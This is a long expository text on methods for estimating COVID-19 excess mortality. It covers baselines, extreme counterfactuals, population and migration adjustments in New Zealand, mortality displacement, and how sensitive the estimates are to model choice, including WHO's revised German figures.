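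Averaging over many smaller units can cancel independent forecast errors, provided the forecasts are unbiased on average. *Forecasted Treatment Effects* (Botosaru, Giacomini and Weidner, 2023) uses this approach to estimate the effects of policies and events that affect everybody, including global pandemics such as COVID-19. The method forecasts each unit from its own history, then averages the differences between observed and forecast outcomes. It does not require a correct model of the random part of each series, but it does require a correct model of any fixed trend. A baseline without the constant, like the one in the earlier example that produced 28,800 false excess deaths, does not meet this requirement.

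Averaging across units does not remove a change that hits every unit at once. If the example country has 50 regions of equal size, the 200 extra deaths a month appear as four in each region, and the average is still four. Botosaru and colleagues state that their basic method assumes no unforecastable common shock occurs between the start of the treatment and its evaluation.

### How far from the data is the counterfactual?

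Even without a break, projecting far beyond the reference period carries a risk that standard intervals omit. King and Zeng give an example in *The Dangers of Extreme Counterfactuals*. A model fitted to past data can estimate with fair certainty how far US presidential approval would fall if inflation rose by 2 percentage points. The same model will produce an estimate for a rise of 200 points, with a wider confidence interval, but that interval is correct only if the model still holds there, which no data can confirm.

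They prove a general version. Take two models that fit about equally well near the centre of the data, x*, and whose slopes never exceed L1 and L2. At another point x, the gap between their predictions can be as large as

(L1 + L2) × |x − x*|

The maximum possible disagreement between two models grows in proportion to the distance from the data. Two particular models may still agree far outside the data, but a good fit to the data does not show whether they will. King and Zeng conclude that searching for a better model is futile without better data, better theory or a different question.

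By one rule of thumb, an observation is near the counterfactual if the distance between them is less than roughly the average distance between pairs of observations. For a model in which deaths follow a trend in calendar time, that average is about 20 months over a 60-month reference period. Only eight of the 60 observations are then near the twelfth projected month, and none are near the twenty-fourth.

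King and Zeng's other test, which checks whether a point lies within the region the observations enclose, cannot detect a change since 2019 in the rule connecting one month's deaths to the next. The explanatory variables in an autoregressive model without a trend are earlier deaths, and its projected inputs stay among values already observed. An input of 6,000 deaths therefore passes the test as easily in month 48 as in month 1. King and Zeng note that such tests depend on which explanatory variables the analyst chooses, and here calendar time is not one of them.

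King and Zeng accept that someone certain of the correct model could ignore a counterfactual's distance from the data. Their reply to critics, *Empirical versus Theoretical Claims about Extreme Counterfactuals*, treats uncertainty about the model as the usual situation. This is certainly true for mortality, where five years of data are seldom enough to determine even whether the model should include a constant.

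### Can a control series replace the assumption?

The standard reply is to add a control series that the shock did not affect. If an unrelated change also raised deaths in a comparable place without the pandemic, the analyst could see the rise there and raise the baseline accordingly. Botosaru and colleagues say such a control must be subject to the common change but not to the treatment, which here is the pandemic.

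Synthetic control builds a comparison series from several places, weighting them so that their average matches the affected place's history before the event. CausalImpact, a software package, estimates how the target series moved with the control series before the event, then uses the controls' later values to project the target. Harvey and Thiele (2020), in *Co-integration and Control*, argue for fitting a time-series model to the target and the controls together, partly because this exposes the assumptions behind the comparison and suggests ways to test them. Their title suggests checking whether the series are co-integrated, meaning that each may wander but some combination of them keeps returning to a stable level.

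Using controls can reverse the estimated effect. *Six Ways to Evaluate a Policy using R*, a tutorial, applies several methods to Proposition 99, California's 1988 tobacco-control measure. Synthetic control estimates that the measure cut annual cigarette sales by 18.9 packs per person, and CausalImpact estimates a cut of 12.8. An ARIMA projection from California's own past sales gives an increase of 4.5 packs. The tutorial attributes the ARIMA result to automated model selection, so the result doesn't prove that every such projection fails. The choice of control also matters, since a comparison with Nevada alone gave a fall of only 5.7 packs, which was not statistically distinguishable from zero.

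California could be compared with 38 other states, but COVID-19 reached nearly every country within months. Celli and colleagues prove that when every unit is exposed, comparisons between units generally cannot recover the effect relative to no exposure. A control that is only partly affected gives a wrong estimate that can look reasonable. Suppose the pandemic raises deaths by 10% in the target country, from 6,000 to 6,600 a month, and by 6% in the control country. The control-based baseline becomes 6,360, so the estimated excess is 240 a month instead of 600.

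During the pandemic, researchers used synthetic controls to study the effects of measures such as lockdowns. *A Study on The Effectiveness of Lock-down Measures to Control The Spread* (2020) builds its comparison group from places that did not apply a given measure, and *Synthetic Control, Synthetic Interventions, and COVID-19 spread* (2020) also uses differences in measures between regions. Because the comparison places had the virus too, their deaths can help estimate mortality in a pandemic without a lockdown, which is very different from mortality in a year without a pandemic.

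Another option, which Botosaru and colleagues suggest, is to use a different outcome in the same population that responds to the common change but not to the treatment. For deaths, this might be a specific cause that the pandemic did not affect, but such causes are scarce because the pandemic altered road traffic, influenza and access to hospitals as well as respiratory disease. Temperature records avoid this problem and allow an analyst to account for a heat wave, but not for a new drug supply or a change in the long-term trend.

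## Which world without the shock is being estimated?

Even an analyst who treats the virus, the lockdowns and the closed borders as one event has to decide what the year would have looked like without it. The obvious choice is a year with neither the virus nor the restrictions. An analyst counting deaths from infection instead needs a year with the same restrictions but no infections. A demographer might start from the people who actually lived in the country that year and calculate how many would have died at ordinary death rates.

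In each case expected deaths come from the same sum:

E = sum over age groups of (people in the group × the group's death rate)

The analyst's choice of a world without the shock determines which population and death rates to use. Suppose a country registered 105,000 deaths in a pandemic year, and that ordinary population growth and death rates would have produced 100,000. Suppose also that restrictions prevented 1,500 deaths from influenza and road accidents, and that the closed border kept out migrants, 200 of whom would have died that year.

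| World without the pandemic | Expected deaths | Excess |
|---|---|---|
| No virus and no restrictions | 100,000 | 5,000 |
| No virus and no restrictions, but the actual population | 99,800 | 5,200 |
| The same restrictions, but no virus | 98,300 | 6,700 |

An autoregressive model fitted to death counts makes this choice by default. It contains no information about population or influenza, so it carries forward the growth and winter mortality of the reference period, as in the first row. In New Zealand, this default led to a public dispute.

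### New Zealand's missing migrants

Karlinsky and Kobak (2021), in *Tracking excess mortality across countries during the COVID-19 pandemic*, used one simple baseline for 103 countries. Madden (2026), in *Covid-19 related excess mortality*, writes it out as

D(t,Y) = α(t) + βY + ε

where D(t,Y) is deaths in week t of year Y, α(t) is a level for each week of the year, and β is the yearly increase. The line is fitted to 2015–2019 and then simply continued.

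Over those five years New Zealand's deaths rose by 2.05% a year and its population by 1.94%, so β mostly measured population growth. In March 2020 the government closed the border, and population growth dropped from 1.9% a year to 0.3%, but the line kept climbing at the old rate. The economist John Gibson raised this objection in 2024, calculating that by the end of 2022 the line implied about 170,000 more residents than the country had. At the average death rate, these nonexistent residents accounted for 240 expected deaths in 2020, 850 in 2021 and 1,290 in 2022. The original baseline had shown fewer deaths than expected over the three years, which New Zealand politicians and health officials cited with satisfaction. When Gibson added total population to the regression, he got an excess of just under 4%, or about 4,000 deaths.

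His three yearly corrections total only about 2,400, much less than the 4,000 or more by which his regression moved the estimate. The difference probably arises because population and calendar time rose almost in step from 2015 to 2019, and the regression doesn't constrain the effect of one extra resident to a plausible death rate.

Even 2,400 is probably too many, because the missing residents were mostly young. Plank (2025), in *Counting the true toll of the Covid-19 pandemic in New Zealand*, agrees that population growth stalled, but points out that most deaths occur among older people, whose numbers kept growing as expected. A hypothetical country with 800,000 people over 65, who die at 3.5% a year, and 4.2 million younger people, who die at 0.15%, would have 34,300 deaths a year, an average rate of 0.69%. If 100,000 young migrants stayed away, expected deaths would fall by 150, but a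 correction based on the average rate would subtract 686.

Gibson considered age but set it aside because New Zealand's overall death rate was flat before the pandemic, with ageing pushing it up about as much as falling death rates within age groups pushed it down. But that balance held while young migrants were arriving. Without them, the older share of the population rises faster, and the overall rate rises even if nobody's individual risk changes. In *Cumulative excess deaths in New Zealand in the COVID-19 era*, a comment on Gibson's paper, Hood (2025) objected that age-standardised mortality has been the norm for centuries. Gibson (2025) replied in the same issue.

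Plank and colleagues estimate trends in death rates by age and sex and apply them to the actual population. Using census-based population figures in their December 2025 addendum, they estimate 899 excess deaths for 2020 to 2022, with an interval from −556 to 2,153. Gibson's estimate of 4,000 is far above that interval, although they note that his method would also give a higher number with the new population figures.

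The addendum also shows the risk of relying on population data. The latest census revision raised the four-year excess from 0.7% to 2.0%, although it was about the same size as earlier revisions, at about 8,900 people a year. The correction between 2013 and 2018 fell mostly on people aged 15 to 60, who seldom die, while the latest one fell mostly on older people.

Karlinsky and Kobak's line uses no population figures, so a new census can't change it, and it works in countries that publish only a count of deaths. It also arguably describes a world without the pandemic, in which the border would have stayed open and some of the people who came through it would have died in New Zealand. For 2020 to 2023 it gave an excess below 1%, close to the first estimate by Plank and colleagues but not to their revised one. Its weakness is that it counts expected deaths in New Zealand for migrants who never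 arrived and who lived or died elsewhere, which makes the country's own toll look smaller than it was.

Official UK figures compared deaths with a five-year average, which missed the ageing of the large generation born just after the Second World War. In *Some statistical aspects of the Covid-19 response*, Wood, Wit and colleagues (2024) aged the population forward week by week from the start of 2020, applying the 2017–2019 death rates to each age group. They found about 95,000 excess deaths by the end of 2022, against 167,356 from the national statistics office. Ageing between 2017 and 2020 had by itself added about 30,000 expected deaths a year. Their estimate assumes that death rates would have stayed at their 2017–2019 level without the pandemic. If rates would have kept falling, the expected number of deaths is too high and the excess too low.

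### Deaths brought forward

After a deadly wave, the survivors are, on average, less frail than the population was before it, so a pre-shock baseline overstates how many of them would ordinarily die. This causes mortality displacement, which demographers also call harvesting.

Suppose that among 100,000 people aged 85 and over, 20,000 are frail, with a 50% risk of dying in the coming year, and the other 80,000 have a 5% risk. The baseline is 14,000 deaths. Just before the year begins, an epidemic kills 3,000 of the frail and 1,000 of the others. If the survivors' risks don't change, 12,450 of them will die during the year, and the old baseline is 1,550 too high. Multiplying the 96,000 survivors by the old average death rate of 14% gives 13,440, which is still 990 too high.

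Now suppose that delayed cancer treatment kills another 1,000 of the survivors, so that the country registers 13,450 deaths. That is 550 fewer than the old baseline, and 10 more than expected if the survivors died at the old average rate. Only a baseline that allows for frailty gives an excess of 1,000.

However, the deficit is not always a mistake. Without the epidemic, 1,550 of its 4,000 victims would have died by the end of the year, so the epidemic raised total deaths over the whole period by 2,450. Over a long enough period the increase shrinks towards zero, because everybody dies eventually. A count of excess deaths therefore means little without its dates, and years of life lost are a better measure of harm over a long period.

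It is hard to tell from death totals how much displacement COVID-19 caused. *Was there a COVID-19 harvesting effect in Northern Italy?*, a 2021 paper, predicted that the pandemic's length would probably hide any deficit in deaths after the worst waves. In *Global Assessment of COVID-19 Mortality Displacement From 2020 to 2024*, Chen, Ye and colleagues (2026) extended the 2015–2019 trends of 34 countries and calculated how much of the early excess a later deficit had offset. The offset was statistically significant in only three countries, Greece (10%), Latvia (21%) and Poland (21%). Among people aged 85 and over, it was significant in 10 of the 13 countries where a deficit followed an excess. This test can detect displacement only if deaths fall below the baseline, so it misses deaths that the first waves brought forward if delayed care or the virus itself kept later deaths from falling that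 far.

A better way is to follow individuals. Holleyman, Barnard and colleagues (2023, *Adjusting expected deaths for mortality displacement during the COVID-19 pandemic*) developed a method on 98,365 hip-fracture patients in England, and Hughes, Barnard and colleagues (2026, *Life lost due to the COVID-19 pandemic*) applied it to the whole country. They estimated each person's risk of death from age, illnesses, vaccination and other factors. For each of the 1.33 million people aged 65 or over who had tested positive, they then simulated 1,000 survival times with the effect of the infection and 1,000 without it. The displacement is the difference between the two medians. Finally, they subtracted each death with COVID-19 on the certificate from the deaths expected in the week when it would otherwise have happened.

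For March 2020 to December 2022, the adjustment raised the estimate of excess deaths at ages 65 and over from 115,243 to 173,651. More than a third of the increase came from men aged 85 and over, whose estimated excess deaths doubled from 21,134 to 42,468. Hughes and colleagues estimate that 23.5% of people aged 65 or over who died with COVID-19 would have died within a year anyway, and that 28% would have lived at least five more years.

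Both percentages are uncertain. The data covered only 130 weeks, so the longer survival times are extrapolations. The simulations also include everyone who tested positive, even those who recovered. If the people who died were frailer than others of their age and sex, more of them would have died during the study period anyway than estimated, and the adjustment is too small.

Wood and colleagues object to the whole procedure. Anyone who dies of one cause can no longer die of another, so an analyst who corrects for COVID-19 alone has in effect assumed that COVID-19 deaths are excess. They imagine a year in which total deaths are 10,000 below the expected number, but 20,000 people die of the chosen cause one day early. The adjusted method reports 10,000 excess deaths. This is a good reason not to read the adjusted figure as the change in the number of deaths. Hughes and colleagues describe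 it as the number of people who died earlier than expected because of the pandemic. By that definition the 10,000 is less absurd, though it still counts a death one day early the same as a death ten years early.

### Winters without influenza

Restrictions against COVID-19 also stopped influenza, which Plank considers the main reason New Zealand had unusually few deaths in 2020. Chen and colleagues estimate that deaths there were 45 per 100,000 people below baseline in 2020 and 16 below in 2021, then 40 above in 2022, when the virus had spread widely. The three-year total of 21 below baseline would be a poor guide to how many people COVID-19 killed in New Zealand.

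Suppose an ordinary winter brings 3,000 influenza deaths, restrictions cut them to 500, and COVID-19 kills 5,000 people. A baseline that assumes an ordinary winter gives an excess of 2,500 deaths. That is the correct net effect of the pandemic and its restrictions, but only half the number of people the virus killed. Madden reports that Karlinsky and Kobak considered excess mortality in developed countries a reasonable lower bound on true COVID-19 deaths for this reason.

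To isolate the effect of COVID-19, an analyst can put the influenza that actually occurred into the baseline. *A penalized distributed lag non-linear Lee-Carter framework for regional weekly mortality forecasting* (2025) does this for French regions. It fits a model to 1990–2019 and projects 2020 to 2024 from observed temperature and influenza activity. Death rates for women aged 70 to 74, in the regions shown, still lay outside the 95% prediction intervals after 2022. Pandemic restrictions suppressed influenza, so using it as a predictor breaks the rule that the shock must not affect a model's predictors. The resulting excess therefore estimates what COVID-19 added in a country that had already suppressed influenza, not the total effect of the pandemic.

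People who survive a winter with unusually few deaths, but would have died in a typical one, are often frail, and some of them die in the next year or two. Deaths then rise above the baseline without any new cause. Wood and colleagues ask why analysts who correct for deaths brought forward don't also correct for postponed deaths. Postponed deaths could account for part of New Zealand's excess in 2022, though Plank and colleagues found that the timing of the excess closely matched that of reported COVID-19 deaths.

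The estimate also depends on which winters the model treats as normal. If the last influenza season before the pandemic had 2,000 fewer deaths than usual, a model that repeats the last year will project every winter to be that mild, and the analyst will overestimate excess deaths by 8,000 over four years. Seasonal moving-average terms reduce this error by spreading the weight over several earlier winters.

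### Matching the baseline to the purpose

| Question | Population | Influenza | Deaths brought forward |
|---|---|---|---|
| How much did the pandemic as a whole change the number of deaths? | Actual, by age (projected, if the effect on migration should count) | Ordinary seasons | Leave in the baseline |
| How many people did infection kill? | Actual, by age | The seasons that occurred | Remove from later expected deaths |
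| Are people dying at an unusual rate now? | Latest actual, by age | Ordinary seasons, so that a bad one is visible | Remove from later expected deaths |

For estimating the total effect, the actual population is usually the better choice, because readers take the result as the harm done to the people who lived there. No all-cause baseline can fully isolate deaths from infection, since deaths from delayed treatment remain in the excess however the analyst handles influenza. Correcting for frailty matters most for surveillance. Holleyman and colleagues developed their method for this purpose, because a baseline that is too high after a deadly wave can hide a new rise in deaths from cancer or heart disease.

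An analyst can still use an autoregressive model for any of the three, but the model has to project death rates for each age group instead of total deaths. The analyst then multiplies those rates by the chosen population. The adjustments for influenza and displaced deaths follow, and each has an error that the model's prediction interval leaves out.

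## How much does the estimate change with the model and its settings?

Two analysts can use the same death records for the same country and still publish different estimates of excess mortality, because each has to choose which earlier years to use, whether to continue a trend, and what kind of curve to fit. Several research groups have measured how much these choices matter by recalculating the excess while changing one choice at a time.

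### Four methods and two kinds of death rate

In *Sensitivity Analysis of Excess Mortality due to the COVID‐19 Pandemic*, Nepomuceno, Klimkin and colleagues (2022) calculated excess mortality in 26 countries for 2020 under 16 scenarios. Eight scenarios combined four ways of calculating the baseline with two kinds of death rate. The crude rate is deaths divided by population. The age-standardised rate applies a country's death rates at each age to a fixed standard population, so that countries with older and younger populations can be compared. The other eight scenarios varied the reference period or replaced weekly data with monthly data.

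The simplest of the four methods used the average rate for the same week in 2015 to 2019. Another added a linear trend to that average, a third fitted a seasonal wave like Serfling's together with a linear trend, and the last fitted a separate trend line for each week of the year. The three methods with a trend gave similar results, but the plain average gave different ones. With age-standardised rates, which had been falling, it produced the smallest excess in every country. Leaving out the trend lowered the excess by 26 deaths per 100,000 people in New Zealand and by about 130 in Lithuania, where the plain average gave about a quarter of the excess found by the other methods.

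With crude rates, the plain average could err in either direction. It gave a higher excess than the other methods in Italy, Poland and the United States, and a lower one in Sweden, Israel and Norway. The direction depends on each country's balance between ageing and falling death rates.

The choice between crude and age-standardised death rates mattered about as much as the choice of method. In Italy and South Korea, switching rates changed the excess by more than 100 deaths per 100,000 when the baseline was a plain average. When the baseline included a trend, the difference shrank to about 45 in Italy and practically nothing in Hungary, Finland and Scotland. This is only partly a modelling problem, because the two rates measure different things. The crude rate measures the deaths a country had, and Italy had many partly because its population is old. The age-standardised rate estimates what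 Italy's death rate would have been if its population had the same age structure as the standard population.

Changing the reference period shifted the estimated excess by 0.1 to 55 deaths per 100,000. In Belgium, a baseline from 2010 to 2019 gave an excess 20% lower than one from 2017 to 2019. Poland's excess was higher with a 2010 to 2019 baseline than with a 2015 to 2019 one, because its age-standardised mortality rate had fallen faster early in the decade. Using monthly instead of weekly data changed the estimates by at most 3.5 deaths per 100,000.

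### Every reference period since 2009

A multiverse analysis tries every version of a calculation that an analyst might choose and reports the whole spread. Levitt, Zonta and Ioannidis (2023), in *Excess death estimates from multiverse analysis in 2009–2021*, varied the reference period, using all 66 periods of consecutive years from 2009 to 2019, from single years to all eleven. For each period in each of 33 high-income countries, they averaged the death rates in five age bands, multiplied each average by the actual population in that band, and compared the result with registered deaths in 2020 and 2021. None of the calculations included a trend.

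Germany's P-score ranged from −4.3% to 4.6%, depending only on the reference period chosen, and Slovakia's from 0.3% to 20.3%. The range for the United States was narrower, from 14.4% to 18.7%. In 21 of the 33 countries, some reference periods produced an excess and others a deficit. Six countries had an excess whatever the period (Czechia, Hungary, Lithuania, Poland, Slovakia and the United States), and six always had a deficit (Australia, Denmark, Iceland, New Zealand, Norway and South Korea).

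The P-scores averaged over all 66 periods with equal weights were 4.6 percentage points lower than those from a 2017–2019 baseline. When Levitt and colleagues halved the weight for each year further back, the results were nearly the same as those from the 2017–2019 baseline.

Simple arithmetic explains most of this. Suppose death rates at each age fall by a fraction g each year, and the middle of the reference period lies c years before the middle of the period being studied. A baseline without a trend is then too high by roughly

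g × c

If mortality falls by 1.5% a year, a 2017–2019 baseline for 2020 and 2021 has c = 2.5 and is nearly 4% too high, while a 2009–2011 baseline has c = 10.5 and is about 16% too high. Estimates should therefore vary most in countries where mortality had fallen fastest, and the published figures fit this pattern. Between 2009–2010 and 2018–2019, relative mortality fell by 2.6 points in the United States, 6.7 in Germany and 23.3 in South Korea. The gaps between their highest and lowest P-scores were 4.3, 8.9 and 23.5 points, respectively.

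The 66 baselines are not equally credible, and Levitt and colleagues accept that projecting 2021 from 2009 alone seems inappropriate. In this respect the spread exaggerates how much sensible analysts would disagree. But none of the baselines continues a trend, so the spread leaves out one of analysts' main disagreements. Nepomuceno and colleagues recommend including a trend, while Levitt and colleagues object that mortality is not guaranteed to keep falling, especially in ageing countries that already have very long life expectancy. If the baseline assumes a steep fall, a country can do very well in a given year and still show an excess.

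That objection is reasonable, but a baseline without a trend assumes that the decline stopped more abruptly than most countries' records suggest. Data from before 2020 can show which assumption worked better in the past, but not whether the decline would have slowed after 2019.

Levitt and colleagues also totalled the excess over different periods. Poland's P-score was 18.1% for 2021, 14.3% for 2020 and 2021 together, and 5.7% for 2018 to 2021. They interpret this kind of shrinkage as a sign that the excess deaths were mostly among people with limited life expectancy. But adding two years with no excess deaths to two pandemic years roughly halves the P-score, to about 7% for Poland, even if every victim would have lived for decades, so most of the shrinkage isn't evidence of how long the victims had left.

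### Different models, the same deaths

Early estimates for Italy's first wave, from February to May 2020, ranged from 25,700 to 51,000 excess deaths. *Assessing COVID-19-Related Excess Mortality Using Multiple Approaches* (Ceccarelli, Dorrucci and colleagues, 2022) applies three published models to the same Italian death records and extends them to the end of 2021. It compares the results with the official estimate, which subtracts the 2015–2019 average from observed deaths.

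| Baseline | Excess 2020 | Excess 2021 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Official average of 2015–2019 | 100,526 | 63,415 | 163,941 |
| Smoothed average of 2015–2019 | 100,530 | 63,421 | 163,951 |
| Seasonal wave with a random shift for each year, 2011–2019 | 99,968 | 65,575 | 165,543 |
| Daily regression with a linear trend and temperature | 116,431 | 76,781 | 193,212 |

The highest total is 18% above the official one. Italy's P-score over the two years was about 13%, so a difference of about 2.3% between the baselines is enough to produce this gap (2.3 divided by 13 is about 18%). The range from 164,000 to 193,000 understates the disagreement, because a group in Seattle had published an estimate of 259,000 for Italy in *The Lancet*.

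The published intervals differ even more than the estimates. For 2020, the smoothed average had a 95% interval from 96,805 to 104,417, which excludes the regression's estimate of 116,431. The seasonal-wave model's interval ran from 81,474 to 117,585, nearly five times as wide. Ceccarelli and colleagues explain that this model's intervals are wide because it forecasts from pre-pandemic data alone. A reader who saw only the smoothed average's interval would think the Italian toll far more certain than it is.

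When Ceccarelli and colleagues varied the reference period, the seasonal-wave model's estimate hardly changed, but the other two models gave much higher estimates with 2011 to 2019 than with 2015 to 2019. For the smoothed average, this is probably because Italy's population was ageing and had fewer deaths early in the decade, so including those years lowers an average that has no trend. Levitt and colleagues found the opposite with age-specific rates, where including earlier years usually raises the baseline. A longer reference period can therefore raise or lower the baseline, depending on whether the series is rising or falling and whether the model includes a trend.

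Autoregressive models can differ in the same way. *Excess mortality in Denmark, Finland, Norway and Sweden during the COVID-19 pandemic* (Forthun, Madsen and colleagues, 2024) projected age- and sex-standardised weekly death rates up to 157 weeks beyond a 2010–2019 reference period. It used an ARIMA model and two models from the exponential smoothing family. STL-ETS removes the seasonal pattern before smoothing the rest, while TBATS represents the seasons with waves and adds autoregressive errors.

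TBATS generally gave the highest baselines, and so the lowest excess mortality, because it put more weight on the most recent trends. None of the three models consistently fitted the pre-pandemic years best, so Forthun and colleagues averaged them with equal weights. Averaging reduces the risk of relying on the worst model, but it also hides how much their estimates differ.

Shortening the reference period to 2015–2019 raised the baseline in all four countries and lowered the excess. Unusual years probably contributed much to this, since each counts for more in a five-year period than in a ten-year one. Denmark had a severe influenza season in 2017/18, and both Denmark and Sweden had unusually few deaths in 2019.

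### Germany's missing 73,000 deaths

In May 2022, WHO published an estimate of 195,000 excess deaths in Germany for 2020 and 2021, with a 95% interval from 161,000 to 229,000. Karlinsky and Kobak's World Mortality Dataset gave 85,123 for the same period. Germany's death registration is very complete, so the gap had to come mainly from the baseline.

*Estimating Global and Country-Specific Excess Mortality During the COVID-19 Pandemic* (Knutson, Aleshin-Guendel and colleagues, 2022) describes WHO's method and explains why it overestimated Germany's excess deaths. WHO checks whether countries miss deaths in their registers and scales up the counts if they seem to. It had unnecessarily scaled up the German counts for 2016 to 2018. Deaths in 2019 were already low, and next to the inflated earlier years they looked like a sharp dip. WHO modelled the yearly trend with a spline, which bent down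 to follow the dip. Extending that curve into 2020 and 2021 gave too few expected deaths and therefore too many excess deaths.

To revise the estimate, WHO's researchers returned to the unscaled counts and replaced the spline with a straight line. *The WHO estimates of excess mortality associated with the COVID-19 pandemic* (Msemburi, Karlinsky and colleagues, December 2022) gives the result as 122,000 excess deaths, with an interval from 101,000 to 143,000. The changes raised the baseline by 73,000 deaths, or about 4% of the roughly 1.9 million expected over the two years. Because the revised P-score was only about 6.5%, this 4% error in the earlier baseline had inflated the excess by 60%.

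The old and new intervals do not overlap, and neither allows for errors in the choice of curve or the correction of the data. According to *Reports of deaths are an exaggeration*, a study of German mortality, a later WHO dataset changed the revised figure again, to 101,505 excess deaths for the same two years. That is fewer than the 115,537 COVID-19 deaths that the German authorities had counted.

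It is still unclear how much of the error the spline caused. Knutson and colleagues report that the spline and the straight line gave similar estimates with the unscaled German counts, which suggests that the faulty correction caused most of the error. Ferenci (2023), in *Comparing methods to predict baseline mortality for excess mortality calculations*, fitted a spline to unscaled German data for 2015 to 2019, and it still turned downwards where a straight line kept rising. However, the data differed slightly. Ferenci used calendar years made of whole weeks, and 2015 had 53 of them, which made deaths in the first year look higher. WHO used monthly data and did not have this problem. Knutson and colleagues agree with Ferenci that the spline has a weakness, acknowledging that it can be sensitive to the last pre-pandemic year.

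WHO made a similar correction for Sweden, raising the counts for 2019 to 2021. Without the correction and with a linear trend, the estimate rose from 11,300 to 13,400. Knutson and colleagues call this virtually unchanged. The revision is small in absolute numbers, but because Sweden's excess was small, it is an increase of 19%.

### How one unusual year bends a projection

An invented example, with death counts roughly the size of Germany's, shows how much the projection depends on the last year of the reference period. Suppose expected deaths rise by 10,000 a year, from 900,000 in the first year of the reference period to 940,000 in the fifth and last, then to 950,000 and 960,000 in the next two years. There is no pandemic, so the true excess is zero. But the fifth year is mild, and only 925,000 people die. The table shows what several baselines project for the following two years.

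| Baseline | Sixth year | Seventh year | False excess over two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight line fitted to all five years | 938,000 | 945,000 | 27,000 |
| Random walk with drift | 931,250 | 937,500 | 41,250 |
| Last year repeated | 925,000 | 925,000 | 60,000 |
| Last year's change continued | 920,000 | 915,000 | 75,000 |
| Five-year average | 917,000 | 917,000 | 76,000 |

A very flexible spline behaves much like the fourth baseline. It passes close to every point and continues in its latest direction beyond the data. Here it projects the drop of 5,000 between the fourth and fifth years as a lasting decline, so one mild year with 15,000 fewer deaths than expected produces 75,000 false excess deaths over the next two years.

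An ARIMA model with two differences and no other terms makes the same projection, and one with a single seasonal difference and no constant repeats the last year. Moving-average terms would reduce the error, but the analyst has to estimate them from the same five years of data.

The five-year average is wrong for a different reason. It has no trend, so it would have produced 70,000 false excess deaths even if the fifth year had been ordinary, with 940,000 deaths. Every other baseline except the repeated last year would then have been exactly right. The average's error is mostly bias, which stays the same from one history to the next, while a flexible curve's error is mostly variance, which depends on random variation in the last year's deaths.

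### A thousand simulated histories

Ferenci tested this trade-off on simulated deaths, for which the true continuation is known. Each simulated history had weekly deaths from 2000 to 2023, made up of a long-term trend, a seasonal wave, random winter peaks like those from influenza, random summer peaks like those from heat waves, and ordinary random variation. Ferenci chose the settings to resemble German data. Each method used only the data up to 2019 to project deaths for 2020 to 2023. Ferenci then compared the projected and simulated yearly totals and repeated the procedure 1,000 times.

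Ferenci tested four methods: an average, a straight line, WHO's spline, and a spline by Acosta and Irizarry. He ran each with several starting years, four shapes for the long-term trend and, for the splines, several degrees of flexibility. The table gives each method's average squared error at its best setting for each shape, so lower numbers are better.

| Trend in simulated deaths | Average | Straight line | WHO spline | Acosta–Irizarry spline |
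|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight | 961 | 70 | 89 | 73 |
| Curved, as in Germany | 930 | 366 | 553 | 388 |
| Constant | 969 | 1,150 | 1,418 | 1,182 |
| Rising, then falling | 8,014 | 10,703 | 8,067 | 8,380 |

The straight line did best in the German case, narrowly ahead of the Acosta–Irizarry spline, but its performance depended heavily on the starting year. An early start added bias because it included years when the trend was different, and a late start added variance because it left few data. When the trend reversed during the reference period, the straight line was the worst of the four.

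The splines did well only when they were stiff. A software setting limits how often WHO's spline can bend. Its default is 10, and Knutson and colleagues say they used the defaults. Ferenci found that 3 worked best, that values above 5 were unacceptable, and that even 5 required a history longer than the five years WHO had used. The Acosta–Irizarry method, which allows few bends by default and switches to a straight line when it has seven years of data or fewer, depended less on the starting year.

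The table makes every method look better than it would have been in practice, because an analyst in 2019 could not have known which setting would turn out best. Ferenci concludes that no method is best for every mortality history and recommends examining each model's fit to past data. Plotting the projection would have shown the German error, since the curve visibly turned against the trend. A more objective check is to have the models predict mortality in earlier years, as the demographer Jonas Schöley did with nine models.

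Ferenci left out ARIMA models, exponential smoothing, and averages of several models, so the results can't be used to compare them with splines or straight lines. The simulation would also be an unfair test for them, because its deaths follow a smooth trend, which suits a straight line, and apart from the winter and summer peaks, random variation in one week has no effect on the next. Real deaths may drift in ways that an autoregressive model can use.

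The warning against flexibility applies to ARIMA models with too many differences and, at least in principle, to neural networks, which usually have many more adjustable parameters than any model in these comparisons. With five to ten years of data, a model that can follow every turn of the series will also fit its noise, and its projection will continue noise from the last year as if it were a trend.

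### Which findings survive a change of model

The timing of the deaths hardly depends on the baseline. Levitt and colleagues plotted relative mortality by year for all 66 reference periods, and each country's curves had almost the same shape but different heights. The Italian models also reproduced the same waves, with a peak in March and April 2020, a quiet summer and a second wave late in the year. This is expected because the difference between reasonable baselines changes slowly, while deaths rise steeply in a wave and then fall.

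In the Nordic comparison, Sweden's excess under the averaged model peaks in 2020, at 75 deaths per 100,000, against 15 or fewer in the other three countries. In 2022 Sweden has the lowest excess, at 25, against 52 in Denmark, 88 in Norway and 130 in Finland. A linear projection from yearly data gives largely similar figures, except for a higher excess in Denmark in 2022.

The countries with the highest and lowest P-scores also tend to be the same from version to version. The United States had the highest P-score of the 33 countries in 50 of the 66 versions and the second highest in 15, and South Korea had the lowest in 59. For most pairs of scenarios, Nepomuceno and colleagues found rank correlations above 0.9, where 1 means an identical ranking.

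Rankings are less stable than they appear from these numbers, because the multiverse analysis varied only the reference period. When Nepomuceno and colleagues added a trend to the average, Lithuania moved from eleventh place to first and Slovakia from fifteenth to tenth. Using crude instead of age-standardised rates put Italy first. It is usually safe to describe a country as among the worst hit, but which country ranks first may depend on the method.

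The order of countries in the middle of the table means little. Six countries in the multiverse analysis, from Austria to Germany, had average ranks between 16.2 and 19.9. Forthun and colleagues estimate 121 excess deaths per 100,000 for Norway and 117 for Sweden over 2020 to 2022, with intervals of 0 to 242 and −6 to 240, so we cannot tell from these estimates which country did better. That comparison mattered a great deal in the debate about Sweden's lighter restrictions.

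When the excess is small, its sign can depend on the model. For Italians under 50 in 2020, the official average gives 1,654 fewer deaths than expected, the seasonal-wave model 183 fewer, and the regression with temperature 334 more. All three differences are small, and they can't establish whether 2020 was more or less deadly than usual for this age group.

WHO's global estimates follow the same pattern. In 2022, Msemburi and colleagues estimated 4.47 million excess deaths for 2020 (a P-score of 8.0%) and 10.36 million for 2021 (18.3%). WHO's 2026 figures are about a fifth lower for 2020 and almost the same for 2021.

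New death records may account for part of that revision. Where WHO has to estimate actual deaths as well as expected deaths, the choice of model can change the result far more than any baseline setting. For Indonesia from January 2020 to June 2021, a model based on indicators such as reported COVID-19 deaths and test results gave 495,000 excess deaths, while a model that scaled up the deaths registered in Jakarta gave 1,024,000. WHO used the higher figure because it prefers data from the country itself, although Jakarta accounts for just over 3% of Indonesia's deaths.

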